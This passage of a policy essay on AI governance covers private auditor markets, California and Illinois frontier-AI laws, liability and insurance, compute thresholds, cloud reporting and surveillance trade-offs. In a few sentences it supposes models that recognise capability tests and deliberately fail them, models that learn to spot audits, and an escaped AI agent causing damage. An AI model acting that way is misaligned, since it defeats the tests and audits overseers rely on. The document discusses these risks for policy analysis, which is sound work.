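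Bullock (2026) describes this plan and a similar one from the policy analyst Dean Ball as opt-in. But in their own paper, Hadfield and Clark propose that governments require companies to buy the service. A requirement matters because the most reckless developer is the least likely to volunteer.

Officials in such a market would judge a few regulators instead of every model. That is easier when harm is common enough to measure, as with crashes of self-driving cars. When catastrophes are rare, officials can learn very little from results. Suppose one private regulator keeps its clients' combined risk of catastrophe at 0.1% a year, while a lax competitor lets it reach 1%. After ten years, the careful regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record, but the lax one still has a 90% chance. If both records were clean, officials would not know which licence to revoke. They would have to examine the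 regulators' methods, which would take much of the expertise the scheme was meant to spare them.

Winter and Bullock like private governance but point out that both plans depend on a highly competent, well-funded government office to oversee the private regulators. Clark (2026) seems open to their approach, which he presented in issue 456 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, as a "third way" between regulating and not regulating.

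### What California and Illinois passed

California's SB 813 began as something close to a regulatory market. The original version, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the state's attorney general designate private organisations, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise.

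That presumption would have given companies a strong reason to join. But if a dangerous model had been certified, the certificate would have encouraged people to use it and then made it harder for them to win compensation.

Legislators dropped the presumption. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a later version of the bill would have created a state commission to write both minimum standards for auditors to apply and stricter safety standards. Amendments of 24 August 2026 removed the commission and the standards, and BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the removal.

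Governor Newsom signed what was left of the bill on 9 September. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation or ending its designation, for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. Developers don't have to hire these auditors. If a developer is sued, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant but doesn't settle the case.

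A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only auditors on a state register may check whether a company's internal controls comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not examine their own work or have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client on the matter under audit. An earlier version would also have banned an auditor from taking a job with a client for a year after an audit. The final law only bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could treat a client leniently and join it soon after the audit ends.

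Registration does not guarantee quality. Auditors must describe their methods and explain why they think the methods work, but the state expressly does not endorse them.

Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to have a safety framework and undergo audits from 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). The framework must cover the risks of models a company uses internally (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)), and some of the worst incidents of 2026 began with such use. The law, SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also creates confidential channels for employees who raise safety concerns (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

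Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls these annual checks "compliance audits" and says no earlier US law required them. Checking compliance is easier than judging whether a safety plan is good enough, and Winter and Bullock want auditors to do both. An auditor that only checks compliance could give a perfect report to a company that followed its safety plan, even if the plan was inadequate.

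Illinois's audit duty begins on the day California's criteria for expert auditors are due, and a year before California's register opens. The first audits may therefore come from organisations that California has not yet vetted.

### One developer and its auditor

Suppose a developer wants to release a frontier model in 2029, when all three laws will be in operation. It has published its safety framework and needs the annual audit that Illinois requires. It chooses an organisation that California has designated, because judges and customers may take that auditor more seriously.

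The developer pays a market rate, and SB 813 bars a designated organisation from accepting a fee that depends on its findings. The framework promises live monitoring of all AI agents in training, but the auditor discovers that staff switched the monitoring off during several runs. If California's rules for registered auditors apply, the auditor's report must describe the problem, suggest remedies where appropriate and list anything the auditor could not examine.

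The audit report goes to the developer. Neither California law requires anyone to send it to the state or lets an official block the release. The developer might restore the monitoring, or it might release the model and promise to do better. If the model later harmed someone, the developer could cite the audit as evidence of care, and the victim's lawyers could ask to see the auditor's findings.

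The next year, the developer needs another audit and can hire somebody else. California bans paying an auditor for a good result, but a law can't easily stop auditors from hoping for repeat business. Suppose an auditor has five clients who pay the same fee. It may lose a fifth of its income if it is strict with one of them, and all of its income if it is lenient and the state finds out. Leniency is then more profitable unless the chance of discovery is above 20%. With only two clients, the threshold is 50%. There are few frontier developers, so their auditors may depend heavily on each one.

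Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate after somebody reports misconduct. The developer is unlikely to complain about a lenient audit, so the report would probably have to come from one of the auditor's employees, whom the law protects from retaliation. The state has not planned a large inspectorate. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of the bill at $5 million to $10 million a year.

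An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better arrangement. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors. In the experiment, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

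A state could copy most of this for AI. Developers would pay into a fund, and a lottery would match them with qualified auditors. This would require hardly any trust in officials, because they wouldn't choose who audits whom. Repeating the measurements would be harder. An inspector can take a second reading from the same chimney, but two teams testing the same AI model may use different prompts and tools and get different results even if both are honest.

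AI auditors may also depend on developers for computing as well as fees. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing services from OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article carried by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The model METR used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR's findings were biased, and they were unflattering to OpenAI. But an auditor that cannot afford to work without the client's help can investigate only as far as the client allows. Public funding for computing would reduce that dependence without requiring officials to judge any model.

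### Liability and what insurance adds

Liability lets developers choose their own safeguards and makes them pay if those safeguards fail, so officials don't have to foresee the accident. Winter and Bullock think the prospect of lawsuits is one of the main reasons companies have to avoid harming many people, but they doubt that current law makes companies careful enough.

Liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent very large harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose an accident would cause $20 trillion of damage, and a safeguard would make it one percentage point less likely. The safeguard is worth $200 billion to society. A developer with $1 trillion in assets saves only $10 billion in expected payments, so it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard for $50 billion. A start-up with $5 billion saves only $50 million. If the accident killed everyone,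 nobody would be left to bring a claim or receive compensation.

Compulsory insurance can correct part of this. If the start-up had to carry $100 billion of cover, the safeguard should lower its yearly premium by about $1 billion, if the insurer could tell the difference. That is 20 times the incentive it had before. The start-up would also pay for the risk every year in advance, instead of betting that nothing would go wrong before it got rich. The insurer would have a reason to inspect the company because its own money would be at stake, so it could do some of the work of a regulator.

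But $1 billion is far less than $200 billion. Insurers have limited assets too, and they prefer risks that don't all materialise at once. If thousands of businesses used the same AI model, one flaw could cause losses for all of them on the same day. Insurers also base prices on past losses, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. An insurer might therefore set the premium too low, or refuse to offer cover at any price. If the law made cover compulsory, refusal would amount to a ban imposed by unelected companies.

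Nuclear power shows the limits of this approach. American reactor owners must carry $500 million of insurance for each site, and after a serious accident all of them would have to contribute to a fund that brings the total to about $16 billion. Federal law limits their liability to that amount. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion. Insurance therefore covers the accidents that a nuclear operator might plausibly cause several times in a century, but the public would bear most of the cost of the worst ones.

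The law professor Gabriel Weil has the most ambitious answer. Bullock summarises his proposal as a combination of insurance requirements, punitive damages and strict liability for certain harms, so that victims need not prove the company was careless. Weil would have courts award extra damages after a smaller accident that could easily have become an uninsurable one. If an escaped AI agent caused $10 million of damage but had a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion, a court could add $1 billion for that risk.

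This would supply some of the missing incentive while the company can still pay. But a judge or jury would have to estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, which is the problem liability was supposed to avoid. If they thought it was one in a million, the extra payment would fall to $1 million. The method also needs a warning accident, and an abrupt catastrophe might come without one.

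### Preparing now and restricting later

Winter and Bullock's own strategy, "radical optionality", is to separate building the ability to regulate from deciding to use it. Governments would avoid heavy rules for now, gather information, hire experts and create flexible legal powers, and restrict AI later if that proved necessary. Announcing the essay in April 2026 through their employer, the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock rested the case on four assumptions:

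- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
- It is profoundly uncertain what such systems will be able to do, what good or harm they will cause, and how society should respond.
- A technology with such large effects on national security will inevitably need some government oversight.
- The institutions for this oversight take years to build, so governments cannot wait for the technology to arrive.

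The second assumption explains why they oppose strict rules today. People who are already confident that AI is either extremely dangerous or harmless will reject this assumption.

Their measures start with reporting and whistleblower protection, followed by audits. They want Congress to establish CAISI, the federal testing body, in law and give it more money and a wider mandate. A reserve of private-sector experts could advise the government in an emergency. The government would write security standards for AI laboratories and could make compliance a condition of federal contracts. Officials would also clarify that companies may share certain safety information without breaking antitrust law.

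Winter and Bullock argue that a policy with a 95% chance of wasting money would still be worth its cost if it had a 5% chance of helping with the most important invention in history. That reasoning could justify almost any programme if one ignored the chance of making things worse. They partly avoid this problem by applying the argument only to measures that cost taxpayers money but hardly slow innovation.

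The strategy mainly addresses doubts about competence. It acknowledges that a government with more powers may be tempted to misuse them, and replies that elected politicians should oversee the agencies. It also leaves out an expansion of emergency powers, pointing to the government's dispute with Anthropic, in which it says officials apparently abused the kind of power that a real emergency might require. It prefers to fund tests, reports and staff, which help a government protect people without giving it much new power to threaten them. It also suggests allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

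These limits make the plan safer but less useful as a fallback. A government with excellent information but no legal power to stop a model would have to ask Congress for that power in the middle of a crisis. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023. They use the figure to argue against a broad federal ban on state AI laws, because Congress might not repeal the ban or replace what it removed. In 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to strip such a ban from a larger bill. But if Congress passes so few laws, "restrict later" may also come too late unless Congress sets up the restriction in advance.

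Oversight by elected politicians also helps less if the politicians are the problem. Winter and Bullock count White House oversight among the safeguards. A commenter on Bullock's AI Frontiers article pointed to a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026 that ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence from the president. An agency without that independence can spend years building expertise and then lose its leaders for giving an unwelcome answer.

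### Triggers and definitions

An if-then rule lets a government prepare a restriction without imposing it yet, because the rule takes effect only when a stated condition, the trigger, occurs. For example, a law could say that if a model takes over a simulated company network in more than half of its attempts, the developer must protect it against theft by a foreign government before release. In AISI's tests, the first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and the later version in six, so only the later version would have triggered the requirement.

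Triggers need less trust in officials' motives, because legislators agree on the condition before they know which company it will affect. Nobody has to predict when the condition will be met, either. But legislators still have to know which abilities would be dangerous, and someone has to run the test fairly. With only ten attempts, the same model could pass or fail by luck, so the rule would have to require more. A model that recognised the test and deliberately failed it would not set off the trigger.

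A law also has to define which models or companies it covers, and that definition can become obsolete faster than the rest of the law. Winter and Bullock's main example is the fixed cost threshold in California's SB 1047. They would let an agency write and update the definition, because an agency can usually act faster than a legislature.

The EU's AI Act shows that regulators need flexibility over the right part of a definition. The AI Office has considerable discretion over which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, but the Act itself makes the model, rather than the company, the thing to regulate. As a result, it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one with a full set of legal duties. The AI Office can adjust the criteria for systemic risk, but only legislators can change the Act's focus on models.

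An agency with the power to update a definition can misuse that power. Lobbyists might persuade officials to raise a threshold just above a favoured company's model, and a hostile administration might lower it to cover an opponent's. Winter and Bullock accept that agencies are less accountable than legislatures, and suggest limiting what the agency may decide. Congress could, for instance, set an upper and a lower limit for a threshold, make the agency publish its reasons for each change, and delay the change long enough for a court to review it. Officials could still correct a mistaken forecast, but would find it much harder to target a particular company.

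### Objections to waiting

Some advocates of regulation think Winter and Bullock are solving the wrong problem, because officials already know enough to write decent rules and lack only the will. SB 1047 was drafted competently enough, but it failed because a governor vetoed it, despite public support for regulating AI. More experts would not have prevented the veto. If government depends more on AI, officials could even become less willing to restrict it.

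Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules should support radical optionality anyway, because it is more likely to become law soon and doesn't stop them from campaigning for more. They are right, as long as preparation doesn't become an excuse for delay. A government's competence can also affect its willingness to regulate, since opponents of new rules often cite its past mistakes. But its general reputation would take many years to improve, so anyone who expects transformative AI soon should put more effort into persuading politicians than into improving that reputation.

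A related objection is that agencies learn to regulate by regulating. Frances Kelsey could spot the weaknesses in the thalidomide application because the FDA reviewed applications routinely and could refuse them. An agency that only collects reports never has to defend a refusal in court or find out which of its rules companies can evade. Winter and Bullock do want agencies to practise handling information and running tests before a crisis, which would teach them part of the job. A government that also wanted practice in making binding decisions could start with a narrow rule where mistakes would do little harm, such as a minimum security standard for storing frontier models.

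The moment to act might also pass unnoticed. Another reader at AI Frontiers objected that "optionality assumes you'll know when to exercise the option", and gave the example of automated decisions that each do too little damage for anyone to sue over. A job applicant might drop from 12th place to 47th, or a borrower might pay 0.4% more. This pattern of small harms resembles the gradual route to catastrophe.

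How much this matters depends on the stakes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI will prove dangerous enough to need strict rules, that the rules do 1 unit of harm whenever they are imposed, and that a catastrophe does 50. Imposing strict rules today does 1 unit of harm. If the government waits, there is no harm in the 80% of cases where AI is safe. In the other 20%, the harm is 1 unit if the government acts in time and 50 if it doesn't. Waiting is better only if the chance that the government fails to act in time in those cases is below about 8%.

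That calculation assumes that early rules would work perfectly, which Winter and Bullock deny. If rules written today would prevent only half of the catastrophes, while a prepared government's later rules would prevent all of them if they came in time, waiting would be better unless the chance of the later rules coming too late exceeded 59%. The disagreement is partly about how bad early rules would be and how much preparation would improve later ones. Bullock concedes that people will not all agree on when AI is dangerous enough to regulate. Triggers are the best available answer, but they work better for a dangerous ability that a test can measure than for a slow loss of human control.

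Finally, the tools of oversight may weaken as AI improves. Whistleblower protection depends on people seeing what a company does, and fewer will see it if AI systems take over more of the research. Courts will find it harder to establish who caused an accident when several companies' AI agents act together with little human direction. Audits lose value if models learn to recognise them. Winter and Bullock's essay does not directly address this problem. Their flexible definitions would let an agency revise a rule that had stopped working, but only if somebody noticed. Rules about chips and data centres should hold up better, because a more capable model still needs physical machines.

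## Which kinds of regulation work without mass surveillance?

A government can enforce rules about chips and data centres by watching the companies that own them, but enforcing rules about what people do with AI on their own computers could mean watching everybody.

Mass surveillance collects information about the population at large, while targeted oversight monitors only a small, known set of firms, facilities or transactions. The distinction depends on whom the information describes, how many people or firms that includes, and how much of their lives or work it exposes, not on how many companies hand over the records. The National Security Agency got its bulk telephone records from a few phone companies, but the records described the calls of millions of Americans.

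Targeted oversight can also become broader without anyone deciding that it should. Since the early 1970s, American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000. At the time, $10,000 was worth about $80,000 in today's money, so few people made transactions that large. Congress and the Treasury kept the threshold at $10,000 for half a century, and by 2023 the government was receiving about 20 million of these reports a year.

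### Shulman's inspectors and Walker's cameras

Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss international mass surveillance as one way to enforce rules on AGI. They summarise Carl Shulman's suggestion that early AI systems could help by searching wiretaps and other intercepted data for signs that somebody was building a more advanced one. Machines could also inspect countries that had signed a treaty. A human inspector who sees military secrets can pass them on, but a machine that could report only violations might be able to inspect everything without revealing those secrets.

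Shulman's inspector would limit what other governments learn, but it would still have access to everything. Each country would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector and that it would do only what its designers intended. If people knew how to guarantee that for advanced AI, they would need the treaty less.

The philosopher Mark Walker argued that people would sabotage a surveillance system that violated their privacy too much. He proposed using cameras that automatically edit people out of the pictures they transmit but leave in anything that looks like a bomb. Sotala and Yampolskiy think this can't be done effectively, because researchers have repeatedly identified individuals in supposedly anonymous data. Latanya Sweeney, for example, showed that a postcode, date of birth and sex are enough to identify most Americans.

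Others wanted citizens to record the authorities in return, an idea that Steve Mann and his colleagues call "sousveillance". Such recordings might expose a violent police officer, but they would be unlikely to expose an official who secretly searches a database.

Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that the public would accept a vast surveillance network just to regulate AGI. They also questioned whether enforcement would require one, since advanced research usually takes large investments that less intrusive methods might detect.

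### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* contains the most developed argument for mass surveillance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

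His main example is an imaginary world in which anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. His argument for surveillance then has five steps:

1. Some future technology may make mass destruction that easy.
2. Among billions of people, a few would use it, whatever the punishment.
3. Nobody could un-invent the technology, keep it secret for long or confiscate ingredients that are everywhere.
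4. Only a state able to detect and stop almost anyone preparing an attack could then protect people.
5. Such a system takes years to build, while the warning might come only days ahead, so the state would need it in advance.

In the system Bostrom imagines, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of its output. He does not recommend building it. He considers it an open question whether a black ball exists, and he says he mostly left out the arguments against surveillance because they are already well known.

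The economist Robin Hanson's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper. Hanson doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and he warned against relying too much on governance. Only nine states have nuclear weapons after eight decades, which gives his doubts some support, but a single exception would be enough to make Bostrom right.

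A few people would almost certainly use such a weapon, but it is much less certain that surveillance could find them. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million might be impossible to deter, which is about 8,000 people worldwide. A system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would flag eight million innocent people, or a thousand for every person it was meant to find. He expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter, but this system would flag ten times as many.

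The last step is the most dangerous politically. A government that built the system in advance could use it against its opponents for decades, whether or not anyone ever drew a black ball. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people afraid to hold unpopular opinions. He suggests that a state could build the system but keep it mostly switched off, and admits that even this would make oppression more likely. The risk of oppression is the central objection for anyone who doubts that governments will show restraint, and Bostrom does not try to show in his paper that the benefits outweigh it.

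The argument also applies less directly to AI than it may seem. Bostrom distinguishes technologies that let individuals cause mass destruction from technologies that tempt powerful states to cause it, and he mentions AI as a possible example of the second. Watching ordinary citizens would do little to stop a race between governments, and he thinks it might make conflict between them worse. The governments would need an agreement they could enforce on each other. AI would resemble his glass-and-battery bomb only if individuals could build or run a catastrophically dangerous system.

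### Why frontier training is hard to hide

Individuals can't currently build a frontier model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 90 days. A gaming card performing 200 trillion operations a second would need about 16,000 years for the same run.

The chips are also hard to get without anyone noticing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that only one to three companies worldwide can do many of the steps in the AI supply chain, while each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He thought international oversight could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, which would each train a frontier model only once or twice a year. If training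 runs kept growing, one in 2030 could use tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. A company could not hide such a site from its builders, its electricity supplier or anyone with satellite pictures.

Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made these huge facilities unnecessary. But as long as frontier training depends on them, officials can find it by looking for the machines, without monitoring people's lives.

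### Where the law draws the line

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power above which a rule applies. Lawmakers use it because a developer can estimate the amount before training begins, whereas a model's dangerous abilities may become clear only afterwards. For a typical language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the values it learns) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

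6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is above the EU's threshold but below California's. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold.

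New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both set the threshold at 10^26 training operations. In California, the total includes any later training the developer does to modify the model, and a state department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions. President Biden's 2023 order also used 10^26, but set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences.

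These thresholds are compromises. The Biden administration set its figure slightly above the largest models of the time, so that the order would affect only the next generation. Belfield expects thresholds to rise so that they still cover only a few systems. That would keep the number of companies under oversight small, but it could exempt dangerous models once they became cheap enough to train. A fixed threshold would cover more companies every year, as the $10,000 rule for banks came to cover more customers.

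### What a cloud provider already knows

Many developers rent computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Heim and colleagues propose that these providers help enforce AI rules, much as banks help enforce laws against money laundering. The providers would keep records of large customers, check what those customers reported and, if necessary, cut them off.

Suppose a company rents 20,000 chips for 100 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. The provider already has the company's name, address, bank details and the IP addresses its staff log in from. Because customers can fake much of this, Heim and colleagues suggest investigating the largest customers as thoroughly as banks investigate risky clients, including checking who ultimately owns them.

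The provider also knows what it charged for, which is almost impossible to fake. From the bill, it can calculate that the customer performed at most 1.7 × 10^26 operations, so the customer might have crossed California's threshold. If the provider also measures that the chips averaged 40% of their top speed, the estimate falls to about 7 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

Electricity use and network traffic give clues about what the customer was doing. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips exchange data with each other in regular patterns but send little to the outside internet, whereas a finished model serving the public has to answer outside requests. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that the industry often already collects such measurements to improve its services.

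A compute provider could send the regulator a report containing the customer's verified identity, the number and type of chips used, the dates, the estimated number of operations and the probable type of work, none of which describes a person's private life. The provider does not need to see the customer's code, training data or model, or anyone's conversations with the model, and providers design their services so that they normally can't.

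Identifying the type of work is the least reliable part. Heim and colleagues cite researchers whose software could tell, with 95% accuracy, which of ten AI designs a job used, but mostly under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre. Suppose a provider runs 2,000 large jobs a year, 20 of which are frontier training runs, and its software is right 95% of the time. It would catch 19 of the 20 but also raise 99 false alarms. The provider could resolve many of these by asking customers to declare their plans in advance and investigating only when the measurements didn't match.

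A dishonest developer could divide a training run among several providers, as money launderers divide their deposits. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much computing power as the last, so if the threshold is slightly above today's models, the developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it. Few companies can offer that much capacity. Providers could also compare their records, although competition law may restrict what they can share.

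The larger gap is that some developers run their own data centres or have close financial ties to their provider. Google, for example, would be reporting on itself. Cloud reporting therefore can't replace duties on developers. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protection in such cases.

Governments have put only small parts of this plan into practice. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreigners who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. But the proposal would also have made the companies verify the identity of every foreign customer, including someone renting a small server for a website, while Heim and colleagues wanted checks only on customers at the frontier. The department had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order a year later.

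In May 2025 the department issued a narrower warning, based on export controls, that companies might need a licence if they knew their chips or services would train AI models for Chinese customers to use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. For environmental reasons, the EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and data traffic. These reports give officials a list of large sites but don't show who is training which models there.

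Cloud companies also hold a lot of data unrelated to frontier AI, including ordinary people's emails and files. In 2022, according to Heim and colleagues, the US government used a foreign intelligence law to make Microsoft give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. A law on cloud reporting should therefore list exactly what a provider may report about its largest customers and forbid officials from using the reporting channel for anything else.

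### From companies to people

Officials can enforce some AI rules by watching a few companies, but others could require them to watch almost anyone.

| Rule | What officials must observe | Whom they must watch |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers | Safety plans, test results and incidents | A handful of companies |
| Chip and data-centre registers | Sales of advanced chips, and the location and size of large sites | Manufacturers, dealers and owners |
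| Customer checks | Who rents computing power at frontier scale, and how much they use | A few large customers |
| Limits on released model weights | Who publishes, downloads and keeps certain files | Developers before release, potentially anyone afterwards |
| Monitoring of individual use | What people ask AI systems to do | Hundreds of millions of users |
| Bans on research | Papers, code, notes and conversations | Researchers, students and hobbyists |

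Customer checks are the limit of targeted oversight. Advanced chips and data centres are scarce, expensive and hard to move, so officials know roughly where to look for them. Files, conversations and ideas can be anywhere and are easy to copy, so officials would have to search everywhere to be certain that nobody had forbidden ones.

A badly drafted rule can amount to mass surveillance even if it only covers hardware. A chip register that included gaming cards, for instance, would cover tens of millions of households, though their cards are far too slow to train a frontier model.

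Each of the other three rules has a narrower version that officials can enforce without watching ordinary people. A government can stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model's weights by watching only the developer, and it can order the main download sites to remove a model that somebody has released. But it would have to search private computers to eliminate the remaining copies. Companies already scan users' files for known images of child abuse, but a model's owner could easily evade similar scans by altering the model slightly.

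AI companies already use automatic filters to refuse some dangerous requests. A filter that blocks a request and keeps no record exposes little about the user. A law requiring companies to store everyone's conversations and report suspicious ones would create mass surveillance run by private companies. Legislators could instead require effective filters and let the police obtain a particular suspect's records with a warrant. Neither measure would affect someone who ran a downloaded model on their own computer.

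Bans on research vary just as widely in how much surveillance they need. Officials could use registers and customer checks to enforce a ban on large training runs. The treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost roughly half a million dollars. That would affect many universities and small companies, but very few households. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, some of which people can do without a computer.

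Bostrom illustrates how such a ban might fail by imagining that the US government outlaws nuclear physics to suppress the glass-and-battery bomb. Universities would close their physics departments, and the expelled students and professors would wonder what the secret was. Some would work it out, and a few of those would tell others to show that they knew.

### A stolen model

Suppose five people steal a frontier model that could help them create a pandemic virus, and run it on eight rented chips. They aren't training anything, so no training threshold applies. The cloud provider sees one small customer among many. Heim and colleagues write that providers cannot currently tell which model a customer is running without looking at the customer's code or data. To find such a group with no other lead, officials would have to inspect the work of everyone who rented or owned a few chips.

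They have a much better chance of preventing the theft. If the model takes up a terabyte, a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in a little over two hours. If the machines storing the model could send data out at only a hundredth of that speed, copying would take nine days, and staff would have time to notice. A rule requiring such precautions places a duty on developers. It would have required real improvements in September 2024, when Belfield reported that no company was at level three of the five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. Level three is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

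If the theft succeeds, the police can investigate it as they would any other serious crime. With warrants, they can examine the suspects' payments, messages and cloud records. This is intrusive, but it starts from evidence of a crime and concerns particular people, so it isn't mass surveillance. The investigation depends on the developer noticing the theft soon enough.

With eight chips, the thieves could run only a small number of copies, far fewer than the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July test. That would restrict a large hacking campaign, but a single copy could explain how to make a virus. The thieves would still need biological materials, and officials can watch the companies that supply them. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored firms should make DNA to order, so that people don't buy their own machines to produce it.

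If a model running on eight chips could cause a catastrophe without any other scarce ingredient, none of these defences would be reliable enough. The thieves would have the equivalent of Bostrom's glass-and-battery bomb, and a government might see no alternative to watching everyone. People who fear mass surveillance therefore have a reason to support strict rules on training, because those rules apply while only a few companies could create such a model.

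### A forbidden algorithm

Suppose a researcher discovers how to train a frontier model with a hundredth of the usual computing power. A run that took 60,000 chips would now take 600 and would fall below a threshold of 10^26 operations. A government might want to ban publication of the method.

Without much surveillance, a government could require the staff of frontier developers to keep an algorithm secret, because there are few such companies and they already keep valuable methods from their competitors. It could also punish anyone who published the algorithm, since the paper would be public, but by then other people would have copies. To prevent publication reliably, officials would have to read the drafts, private messages and unfinished code of everyone who might discover the algorithm.

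Governments have struggled to suppress technical knowledge even with strong legal powers. In March 1979 the US government obtained a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. In the 1990s, the US government classified strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its code as a book, which they could legally send overseas, and people abroad scanned it into computers.

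Asking researchers to keep quiet voluntarily creates a different problem. In the 1930s, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues not to publish work on nuclear chain reactions. As Bostrom points out, a scientist in that position will persuade hardly anyone without explaining the danger, and explaining it spreads the idea.

Bostrom considers censorship a temporary measure at best, because somebody else can make the same discovery. Even a short delay could be useful if officials spent it lowering the threshold to 10^24 operations. They would then have to watch every organisation with several hundred advanced chips, which cost many millions of dollars. There might be thousands of these organisations instead of ten, but the oversight would still be targeted. After another hundredfold improvement, six chips would be enough, and officials would have to check anyone who could afford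 to spend the price of a small house on chips.

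## Can compliance be checked without spying, and for how long?

Enforcing a rule can expose secrets, even if the rule covers only a few data centres. A site that trains frontier models holds the models, the methods used to build them, customers' conversations and perhaps military work. Its owner won't let a rival's inspectors read all of that. The verifier has to learn whether the operator followed the rule while learning as little else as possible.

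In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks. The first is to check that declared work is what the operator claims and complies with the rules. The second is to check that nobody is doing undeclared work, whether on spare chips in a known data centre or at a hidden site.

### Checking work without reading it

Most of the methods rely on a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing one letter of the data produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data. An operator that hands over a hash today can keep the data secret and still prove later that the data is unchanged.

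Hashes can be used in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area inside a chip. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how an auditor could use one. The chip encrypts what it stores in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. When a program starts, the chip calculates the program's hash and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor anywhere can check the signature and compare the hash with that of an approved program. That program might run only models on an agreed list, or log how much computing each job used without revealing what users wrote.

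Remote attestation proves that a particular program started on a genuine chip, but not that the program behaves as the auditor expects, so somebody has to examine the code first. It also depends on the manufacturer having kept its keys safe and the owner not having tampered with the chip. A company renting computers from Amazon can reasonably assume both. Under a treaty, however, the suspected cheat is a state that holds the chips and may be able to pressure the manufacturer.

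Even a perfect environment would not stop an operator from running a second program on the same machine without telling the auditor. Gloria Z calculates that an operator who diverted 1% of a 10,000-chip data centre could reach 10^24 operations, the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 100 days.

Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use TEEs to keep some AI conversations private, so companies have a commercial reason to improve TEEs. But *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Google's nor Amazon's main service for renting AI models yet offers customers this kind of proof.

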